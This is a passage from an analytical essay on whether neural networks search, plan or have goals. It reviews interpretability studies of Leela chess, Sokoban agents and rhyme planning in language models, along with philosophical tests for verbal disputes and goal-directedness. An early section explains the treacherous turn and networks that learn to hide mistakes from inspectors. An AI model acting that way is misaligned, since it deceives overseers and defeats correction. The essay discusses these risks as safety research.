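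Dependence between the choices shows that the problem is hard, but not that the robot solved it. Someone else might have worked out the twenty turns and stored them in its memory. We can test this by moving the exit. A robot that plans from a floor plan can find a new sequence of turns, while a robot with a stored list will go to the old exit. *The Road to Wanting* makes the same comparison between a driver who has memorised rules such as "sharp left at the gas station" and one who has learned the street map.

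The thermostats can also handle some changes of goal. If the office manager wants the rooms at 18 degrees instead of 20, she turns down the dials. But suppose all twenty rooms are cold and the fuse will blow if more than twelve heaters are on at once. Whether to turn on one heater now depends on how many others are on, and the thermostats will switch on all twenty and blow the fuse. A planner that could predict this would choose twelve rooms to heat.

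A single test of this kind may mislead, because an animal or machine that adapts to one change has not necessarily searched for its new response. In 1915, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out again to fetch the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and she did this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. According to If Anyone Builds It, this second wasp may have learned from experience, or she may just have had a further rule about when to skip a step.

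### What depends on the definition

Hubinger and colleagues wanted a definition that would help to identify dangerous systems. An especially serious danger is what AI safety writers call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people can still correct it and pursues a different goal once they cannot. A system that searches could arrive at this strategy without having practised it, because it would only have to consider the plan, predict its success, and give it a high score. If someone could find the search inside a network, they might also be able to find the objective that guides it and check whether it is the right one, or even replace it.

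Describing a machine as searching suggests these possibilities only if "search" is defined strictly enough to exclude thermostats. A thermostat with a stuck sensor may overheat a house, but it won't pretend to work properly while an engineer is inspecting it.

The strict definition can also be falsely reassuring. Demski says that a system that controls without selecting might go badly wrong, though not through a treacherous turn that it had explicitly planned. Gao thinks that systems without search could even deceive people, either because they learned deceptive behaviour from examples in their training data or because they have heuristics that happen to get results by misleading someone. For example, a network trained to please customers could gradually learn habits that hide its mistakes without ever considering a plan to do so, and an inspector who checked only for search would miss this.

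A system can also be dangerous even if it searches only some of the time. An accountant who works honestly all day but spends ten minutes each evening planning a theft is closer to a full-time thief than to her honest colleagues in the risk she poses to the company's money.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a note that they are ultimately worried about powerful optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Their definition therefore picks out a mechanism they expect to be dangerous, rather than the danger itself. It seems best to keep both terms and use them for different warnings. If a network searches, we should worry about strategies that nobody has seen it use. The concern with a network that reliably steers outcomes without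 searching is what its habits will lead to in conditions that differ from its training, where they may fail completely or continue to work towards the wrong result.

### Is it worth looking for search?

Researchers who wanted to look for search inside networks soon found that they could not agree on a definition. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) argues that the project may be too confused to be worth pursuing. Researchers may miss the kind of search a network uses if their definition is too narrow, and they can't check for search if it is too wide.

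Search is hard to define because search methods vary so much. One method generates random options and keeps the best. Gradient descent, which is usually used to train neural networks, keeps a single option and repeatedly adjusts it. Binary search starts with all the options and discards half of those left at each step. Other methods look for good outcomes and work backwards to actions, or look for points that every good route must pass through. To cover all these, *Searching for Searching for Search* defines search as a process that generates sets of options for actions, outcomes or points in between, uses them to generate new sets, and finally chooses an action. It calls this definition "useless" as a guide to finding search in a network. For example, the definition allows a step that keeps the same options and changes how the system considers its input, and it is hard to think of a calculation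 that could not count as such a step.

Many networks pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each output, so they cannot keep searching until they find a solution. At best they approximate such a search with a series of heuristics, which makes them collections of heuristics, just like networks that follow rules. Many forms of search may also lack a single objective, in which case finding the search would not show what the network is optimising for.

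This is a strong argument against looking for search in general, but a weaker one against looking for a particular kind of search in a particular task. Researchers can ask whether a chess-playing network represents positions several moves ahead and whether those representations affect its choice of move, and some have. *Searching for Searching for Search* accepts that looking for one specific method might be worth trying, but says it would fail if the network's method were unlike anything people would think of.

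It prefers to look for smaller steps, such as generating, scoring, comparing or eliminating options, and suggests that finding even one would be strong evidence of search. That seems too optimistic. An image classifier scores the options "cat" and "dog" and reports the higher one, but few people would say that it searches. Researchers would also need to show how the steps work together, for instance that a low score makes the network drop one plan and consider another.

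## Do trained neural networks plan, or do they apply a stock of learned rules?

A chess engine that plays out possible moves and compares the results plans by almost any definition. Many current language models also plan in readable text. Given a hard problem, they write out an approach, identify a mistake and try something else. The dispute is about what happens inside a network with no built-in search procedure between receiving a chess position or a line of verse and producing a single move or word. The network might work out what would happen later and choose accordingly, or it might have learned many heuristics, such as which moves usually work in certain kinds of position, and apply whichever ones fit.

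Both kinds of network could play equally well, so researchers have tried to settle the matter by examining the calculations themselves.

### Probing and patching

As a network processes an input, it passes lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. In probing, researchers train a small separate program, the probe, to predict some fact from these activations. If a probe can predict which move the network will make two turns later, the activations already contain information about that move.

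Probing has two weaknesses. First, the probe may compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network, so researchers usually train another probe on a network with random settings and check that this second probe does much worse. Second, a network may contain information that it never uses, just as a woman's accent may reveal where she grew up without affecting what she decides to say.

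Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a particular piece of its activations. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy that piece from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the output changes, the network used information in the original piece.

### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search. The paper studies the network alone, which processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability. Even without search, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test where it stores information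 about a particular move.

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it, and then moving a rook to h4, which is checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network works out this sequence before it moves the knight, it should hold information about the rook move somewhere, and h4 is a natural place to look.

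For each puzzle, they made a second version of the position with one small change, chosen because it strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, copying the activations for the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

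They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this one link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

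Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead, meaning that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect its present choice. They do not call it search, because they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela could solve and the weaker network could not. The results therefore show what the network does in some difficult positions, which are unlike most positions in chess.

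A further experiment makes it less likely that h4 matters only because of a learned heuristic, such as giving up a knight near the enemy king whenever a rook could then reach an open line. Such a rule would also depend on information about h4, without anything in the network representing a sequence of moves. Leela has attention heads that link squares a rook's move apart, and others for knights and bishops. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the equivalent for the other pieces. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. The network apparently uses information about what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

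Patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect. This is puzzling, because a person who considers giving up a knight has to think about the capture that follows. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these positions.

### Does it compare one line with another?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer sequences. The fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, and the seventh had a small but detectable effect. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth and seventh. It is most active when the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. It responds to this pattern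 in moves one to three, three to five and five to seven.

One could describe this head either as part of a general method for looking ahead or as a rule, which the network applies several times, for recognising sacrifices. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two moves at least a 30% chance and predicted with confidence what would follow each. Only about 600 of 4,062,423 puzzles met all his conditions. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. He concludes that the network considers alternatives.

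This result has a simpler explanation, though. Leela gives every legal move a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If two moves are equally likely and patching lowers the score of one by 1, the probability of the other rises from 50% to 73%, even though its own score hasn't changed. The experiment is good evidence that Leela follows both lines, but it doesn't show that the network compares them before the final step.

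*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a newer Leela network mostly assesses candidate moves separately. The researchers broke the network's calculations into simpler components called features. For the network's two most likely moves in each position, they identified the 100 features that affected each move most. On average, the two sets shared about 7% of their combined features, or roughly 13 features. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the sets shared under 2%, or about three features. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but later features for the other move by 1.8%.

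Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. It is consistent with a process that scores each move on its own and then picks the move with the highest score. An image classifier scores "cat" and "dog" in the same way, and it is debatable whether either process compares options in the sense that search requires.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

We can find look-ahead in a network without knowing how much it influences the network's play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela, the network Jenner and colleagues studied, would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which Leela would have chosen the winning move if stopped at some intermediate layer, but chose a different move in its final output. In each puzzle, Leela would have played the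 rest of the winning line correctly if someone had made the first move for it. Nearly half of these lines ended in checkmate.

Look-ahead worked much as usual in these positions. The squares of future moves still had unusually large effects, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles that Leela solved. But Leela's later layers increasingly favoured safe play, which overrode the result of the look-ahead. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

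Leela learned by imitating a search. When the researchers ran that search on these positions, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move, so the training goal does not explain the network's mistakes. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and applied it in positions where safety was the wrong priority.

In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can checkmate in one move, but the newer network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. A program that tried each legal move and checked whether the game was over would never miss the checkmate, so whatever look-ahead the network performs is much less dependable than an ordinary search.

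### Planning to push boxes

Researchers have found clearer evidence in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues chose not to build a planning method into their network. Its flexible design processes the board several times before each action, and it could learn to plan through ordinary trial-and-error training if planning was useful. Their evidence for planning was the network's behaviour. It learned from relatively little data, could handle different numbers of boxes, and improved its success rate by 4.7% if it saw the opening position ten times before it had to act. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a retrained version, the benefit of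 extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

Extra time would not help a system that looked up a stored response, since it would find the same response again. But if extra time does help a network, we can't tell from that alone what the network does with it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count a network as planning only if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

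The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the activations for a single square and had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it could not have computed much of the prediction itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and they became more accurate when the player was made to stand still for five steps.

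To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to represent the player avoiding the short route and starting along the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% after random alterations. A similar experiment with routes for boxes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% after random alterations.

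This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the network seems to follow an attractive route, find it blocked and switch to another.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by working out how a similar network builds its routes. In a simplified example, a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 7, so the player must push it right from squares 1 to 6 in turn. The network first marks "push right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 6, beside the target. It then extends each mark one square at a time, to 2 and 5, and then to 3 and 4. Two extensions complete the route, whereas working forwards from the box alone would take five.

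Obstacles produce negative marks, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, letting another route develop. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger marks suppresses the other. The network thus generates possibilities, eliminates some and selects among the rest, and these processes affect one another. Like most people, it does this without listing and scoring complete routes.

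Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 groups of activations, called channels, that store these routes. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

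The network plans, by Bush and colleagues' definition or something very close to it, because of how its simple rules work together. Each connection that extends a route follows one such rule: if a push to the right will happen on this square, mark the next square too. A critic who examined the connections one by one would find only these rules, just as a visitor to Leibniz's mill would find only parts pushing one another.

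### When the rules do not build on one another

Some networks seem to be collections of separate rules. In Othello, a player captures a row of the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of her own. Researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves until it could predict legal next moves. Probes could then read the state of the board from the network's activations, although nobody had shown it a board. This looked like evidence that the network had learned how the game works.

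The 2024 LessWrong forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that the network works out the state of the board by adding up the results of many independent rules, each covering a small area. One rule might be that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the disc on B4 has probably changed colour. The analysis did not rule out a more general method alongside these rules, but found no need to assume one. Sandmann and colleagues mention a similar result by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a set of heuristics.

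The Othello result is a reason for caution about probes, which may find a simple description of the board even if the network computed it in a messy way. The same could be true of a simple description of a future move. But the result is not direct evidence against planning, because the network was trained to predict legal moves, not good ones, and that does not require looking ahead.

A comparison with the Sokoban network also shows why "planning or heuristics" is a misleading choice. Both networks use local rules. In the Sokoban network, each rule starts from the result of the previous one, so a few rules can produce a route the network has never encountered. In the account of the Othello network, each rule contributes separately to a total, so running the other rules for longer cannot make up for a missing one. Researchers can investigate whether a network's rules build on one another without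 deciding whether to call that planning.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose it has to add a rhyming second line to "She felt a sudden sense of fright". It might choose the word "night" before it begins the line and write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Or it might begin the line without having chosen an ending and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Researchers call the second method improvisation.

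In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore affected the words that came before it.

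Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a definition. They say a model plans if it selects a future word and generates the words in between to lead to it. They tested for this by looking for causes inside the model rather than judging the finished text. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, wrote the same kind of verse by improvising. On short programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, even across very similar problems and from one word to the next. Further training to follow instructions refined its existing planning rather than creating it.

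These criteria are narrow enough to exclude some models that rhyme and wide enough to include others. Claude and Gemma completed the same rhyming task in different ways, so success at rhyming is poor evidence of planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen use a similar definition. A representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later and also shapes the text before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models planned more. But even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets.

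Rhymes are a tricky test of planning because the first line already contains the sound that the second line needs. An activation at the line break that represents "-ight" may be a record of "fright" rather than a preparation for "night". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between two findings. If a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better from one position than from others, that position holds a representation compatible with planning. The position counts as a place where the model plans only if replacing its activations with those from a different couplet substantially redirects the rhyme.

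Models of similar size give different results on this kind of test, so size can't be the whole explanation. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. Altering the model's activations at that first line break can change the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but the paper reports that it is not active at the line break and that altering the activations there does not change the rhyme.

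*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) found no sign at the line break that the open models it tested had already chosen a rhyme, across 444 test pairs and 8,640 lines of verse. Altering the activations there strongly affected the next word, but the effect disappeared before the end of the line. The study offers three possible explanations. The models may have been too small, since the study estimates that the Claude model is 100 to 1,000 times their size. The tool that breaks their calculations into features may have missed the plan. Or the models may choose the rhyme only when they reach the end of the line.

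Researchers could test the first two explanations with larger models and better tools, so the disagreement is about how networks work rather than what words mean. The answer also seems unlikely to be the same for all language models. There is good evidence that Claude planned and that Gemma-2-2B improvised, and the two results don't contradict each other.

### Judging Leela by three definitions

Careful studies of the chess network Leela show how much the answer depends on the definition of planning. If planning requires an explicit comparison of several candidates, as the strict definition of search does, the answer still depends on what must be compared. Leela scores each legal move and favours the one with the highest score. If that is enough, it plans in every position, but so does any network that chooses from a list. If it must instead compare what the moves would lead to, the evidence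 is mostly against planning. Leela follows more than one line in some positions, but nobody has found a step at which it gives up one line because another turned out better.

Leela also estimates the chance of winning from any position it is given. In 97% of the puzzles that it solved and then got wrong, its estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. Comparing these estimates would have ruled out the chosen move, so something other than a comparison of outcomes decided the move, at least in these positions.

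If planning means any causal use of a represented future move, Leela plans in many difficult positions. The evidence is strong because patching, blocked links and probes all support it. Leela may plan even when it plays the wrong move. In more than 10% of the puzzles that it solved and then got wrong, blocking the link from the third move to the first still lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. The representation was affecting the output, but not enough to make Leela play the correct move. A plan should probably still count under this definition when a habit overrides it, since a person who works out a winning sacrifice and then is too nervous to play it has still planned it.

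The third definition counts success at tasks that need foresight as planning. Without any search, Leela solves 88.6% of a set of 10,000 puzzles that each have one clearly winning line, so by this definition it plans. The definition is easy to apply, but it does not take into account how the network succeeds. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that the training data for the newer Leela network came from games played with search, and that the network learned to reproduce how often the search had visited each move. Some of the foresight in its moves may therefore come from the search it copied. The definition can also be too narrow, because it excludes cases where Leela worked through a puzzle but still got it wrong.

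People who give different answers about Leela may disagree about the network, about the word, or about both.

| Question | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|
| Does the network represent the third move itself, or only a feature of the position that makes the move possible? | The network. The experiment with rook, knight and bishop heads favours the move itself. |
| Does one line of play affect the assessment of another before the final scores? | The network. The small effects between pathways suggest that it does so very little. |
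| How often does it look ahead in ordinary positions? | The network. The main experiments used difficult puzzles. |
| Is it a comparison if the network scores each move separately and the highest score wins? | The word. |
| Does a system plan if it looks ahead but a learned preference overrules the result? | The word. |
| Is it planning to apply one learned pattern to moves one to three, and again to moves three to five? | Partly both. Researchers can find out whether the second use depends on the result of the first, but not whether that is enough to call it planning. |

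Two researchers could agree on every fact about the chess network Leela, and make the same predictions about its next game, yet disagree about whether it plans. One might say that it does, because it uses future moves to choose present ones. The other might say that it does not, because it can detect a checkmate, rate the resulting position as better, and still play another move.

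## How can one test whether an ascription says anything?

William James described an argument much like the one about whether the chess network Leela plans. A man walks round a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the tree, but people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. If going round something means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. James thought people who made this distinction would have nothing left to dispute.

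### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers turns James's remedy into a test that people can use even if they can't define their words. Roughly, he calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. To check, both sides stop using the word and look for another sentence they disagree about whose truth would help settle the original dispute. If they find one, they can argue about that instead; otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal.

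For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends numbering each side's definition. The two people who disagreed about whether a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees could use "wants₁" to mean acting to bring about a state, and doing so again after a disturbance, and "wants₂" to mean reasoning about what to do as humans reason. Both would then agree that the thermostat wants₁ the room to be at 20 degrees but does not want₂ it. Neither can name anything about the thermostat that the other denies, so their dispute was verbal.

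The dispute between McCarthy and Searle, by contrast, remains even if both give up the word "believes". They can still ask whether anything about the thermostat, apart from people's reasons for installing it, connects the bend in its metal strip with the temperature of the room and not just with the temperature of the strip. Searle would say no, and McCarthy's criteria seem to require some kind of yes, so the dispute is at least partly about thermostats. If someone suspects that "connects" is ambiguous too, the two sides can ban that word and try again.

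People often resist the conclusion that a dispute is verbal. They accept every fact about wants₁ and wants₂ but insist that there is a further question about which one is real wanting. Chalmers answers that this is a question for people who study language, and that nothing else depends on it. He grants that words sometimes have practical consequences, as in laws and contracts. If a law required a licence for any machine that plans, the owner of a chess network would care a great deal whether the network counted as planning, even if nobody disagreed about how it worked.

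Chalmers also describes an exception, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, speakers who stopped using it could no longer state any of their moral disagreements, but those disagreements might still be real. He thinks that in English this happens only with words for especially basic concepts.

The test therefore takes some patience. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that a dispute should be declared over if it really is merely verbal. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, complains that philosophers readily call disputes merely verbal without much thought about what such a dispute is. Anyone who dismissed the question of whether Leela plans as merely verbal would never have asked whether the network gives up one line of play because another turned out better.

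### Several successors to one word

When people find that a word covers several things, they can replace the vague concept with a more exact one that serves the purposes of some inquiry. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). His example was "fish", which once covered almost anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could discover many more general truths about the remaining animals.

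Carnap said that the replacement for a concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases, exact, fruitful (meaning that it helps people state general laws), and as simple as the other three requirements allow. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false, so a whaler who calls the whale a fish, using the old concept, is not mistaken about whales.

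A word can have more than one successor, because people want it for different purposes. An engineer who needs to know whether a robot will still find the exit after someone moves it could use "plans" for choosing a route with a map. A biologist studying how animals survive the winter might want a word that also covers squirrels that bury nuts by instinct. Chalmers similarly recommends listing the jobs we want beliefs to do, such as explaining actions or being true or false, and finding out which states do which jobs, instead of asking what belief is.

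*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and defines agency in terms of deliberate choice because its subject is theories of free will. Other papers aim for a more general concept. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat does not meet the minimum for agency because it only compares the temperature with its set point and does not weigh how much the difference matters. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires a system to anticipate, so correcting errors after they occur is not enough for agency in its strong sense. Both papers exclude the thermostat, but for different reasons, so they may not mean the same thing by "agent".

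Someone could choose a definition just because it gives the verdict they want. Carnap's requirement that a definition be fruitful offers some protection, since a definition that merely excludes thermostats would not help anyone predict or explain anything. Several researchers have tried to strengthen this protection by calculating how much ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict what it does.

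### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They consider two ways to explain a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that takes it from its inputs to its outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the action that best serves it. Given a record of what the system did, the probability that it is an agent is

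*P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).*

*A* is a sum over every goal the system might have. Each term is the goal's prior probability (how likely it seemed before anyone observed the system) multiplied by the probability that an agent with that goal would have behaved this way. *D* is the same sum for rules. The formula assumes that agents and devices were equally likely beforehand.

In the most general version, a goal or rule whose description is *n* bits long gets a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the prior. A contrived goal takes more bits to describe and therefore gets a low prior. Newton's laws already predict the path of a falling stone, while the goal of reaching the ground would need an addition to explain why the stone follows a parabola. By contrast, "it wants to win at Go" is a short description of the network in AlphaGo, which plays Go well even without the program's search.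 Describing that network as a device would require listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge". The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". If the two descriptions also predict the same switching, even a year of observations would not change the odds between them.

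### A mover and a wall

To illustrate the method, suppose something moves north, south, east or west on a grid at each step. Under the goal hypothesis, it is heading for one of 16 places, each equally likely. Under the rule hypothesis, it follows a rule to move in one fixed direction, and the four directions are equally likely. Under either hypothesis, it makes the predicted move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30.

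The mover takes ten steps east, and just one of the 16 places lies directly to the east. That goal predicts all ten moves, and so does the rule "always go east". The other goals and rules predict these moves so badly that we can ignore them. The odds in favour of the rule are therefore

*(1/4 × 0.9¹⁰) ÷ (1/16 × 0.9¹⁰) = 4 to 1.*

Both hypotheses fit equally well, but the goal hypothesis spread its prior over four times as many possibilities.

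The mover now reaches a wall that it could not see before, and takes three steps north to reach its end. A mover that wanted to reach the place behind the wall would do this, but one that always went east would keep pushing at the wall. Each of the three steps is 0.9 ÷ (1/30) = 27 times as likely if the mover has the goal. Together they multiply the odds by 27³ = 19,683, bringing them to about 4,900 to 1 in favour of the goal.

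A defender of the rule can improve it by having it specify both a usual direction and a direction to take at a wall, each of which can be any of the four. "Go east, but go north at a wall" predicts all 13 moves. But there are now 16 possible rules instead of four, so each has a prior of 1/16, the same as each goal, and the odds between the rule and the goal are even. If the place the mover wants is directly behind the wall, it will next go one step east and three steps south. The improved rule predicts the step east but not the steps south, so the odds return to 19,683 to 1 for the goal.

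| Moves so far | What a rule specifies | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 east | A direction | 4 to 1 for the rule |
| 10 east, 3 north | A direction | About 4,900 to 1 for the goal |
| 10 east, 3 north | A direction and a response to walls | Even |
| 10 east, 3 north, 1 east, 3 south | A direction and a response to walls | 19,683 to 1 for the goal |

A defender of an ascription could write a new rule after every move, just as a sceptic about animal cognition can always add another learned association. The calculation permits such additions but counts each one against the explanation.

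### Experiments on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a yellow triangle in a small maze with four coloured balloons. In their model, a device responds to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds still favoured an agent, by about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by following simple rules.

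In another test, the triangle started towards one balloon, then changed course and went to another. If agents could have only one goal, the odds were about a trillion to one that it was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. Both odds are correct for the explanations they compare, but the best explanation may not be among them. For example, a triangle that moved at random was classified as a device with a probability of 92%, although neither kind of explanation predicted its moves well.

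Allowing every possible rule does not solve this problem. A rule can contain a program that works out the best route to a goal, and then the description of the system as a device is longer than its description as an agent only by the length of that program. The agent description's advantage therefore can't exceed a fixed limit, however long anyone observes the system. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute. They note that almost everything might then look like an agent, because the calculations needed to pursue a goal would not be penalised, so they also suggest a heavier penalty for long descriptions of goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the verdict, and we can't determine how large they should be by observing the system.

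### How much better than chance?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does, without using a rival hypothesis about rules. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Because a system may pursue a goal badly, they compare it with imaginary agents that have the same goal but different levels of skill. Each agent acts as randomly as its level of skill allows, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to.

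For a single decision, an imaginary agent chooses each action with probability

*p(action) = e^(β × value of the action) ÷ (the sum of this expression over all actions),*

where the value of an action is how much it is expected to further the goal. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best:

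*MEG = average of ln p(actual action) − ln(1/number of actions).*

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The imaginary mouse that predicts it best also does so 80% of the time. The average log probability this gives to the real mouse's actions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always runs away, because that is equally unlikely to happen by accident. A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect.

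MacDermott and colleagues measured how goal-directed the best possible behaviour was in a small grid world with a cliff and an unpredictable wind. The score was 37.8 if the goal was a single square, but between 16 and 22 if it covered two to four squares. More ways of behaving succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. When a program searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the system always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour better.

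MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but we can calculate a score for one. Suppose a thermostat decides every five minutes whether to heat a room, and heats it exactly when it is too cold. If we treat each decision as a separate problem, the thermostat scores 0.69 each time, the same as the perfect mouse. Over a day it makes 288 decisions and scores about 200. A chess player who makes 40 moves, with 30 legal moves to choose from each time, can score at most 40 × ln 30, or about 136. If the thermostat decided every 30 seconds, its daily score would be about 2,000.

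This does not mean that the thermostat is cleverer than the chess player. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG can be understood as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal rather than acting at random, and a thermostat provides such evidence constantly. The search efficiency that Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated for amoebas similarly depends on the size of the steps.

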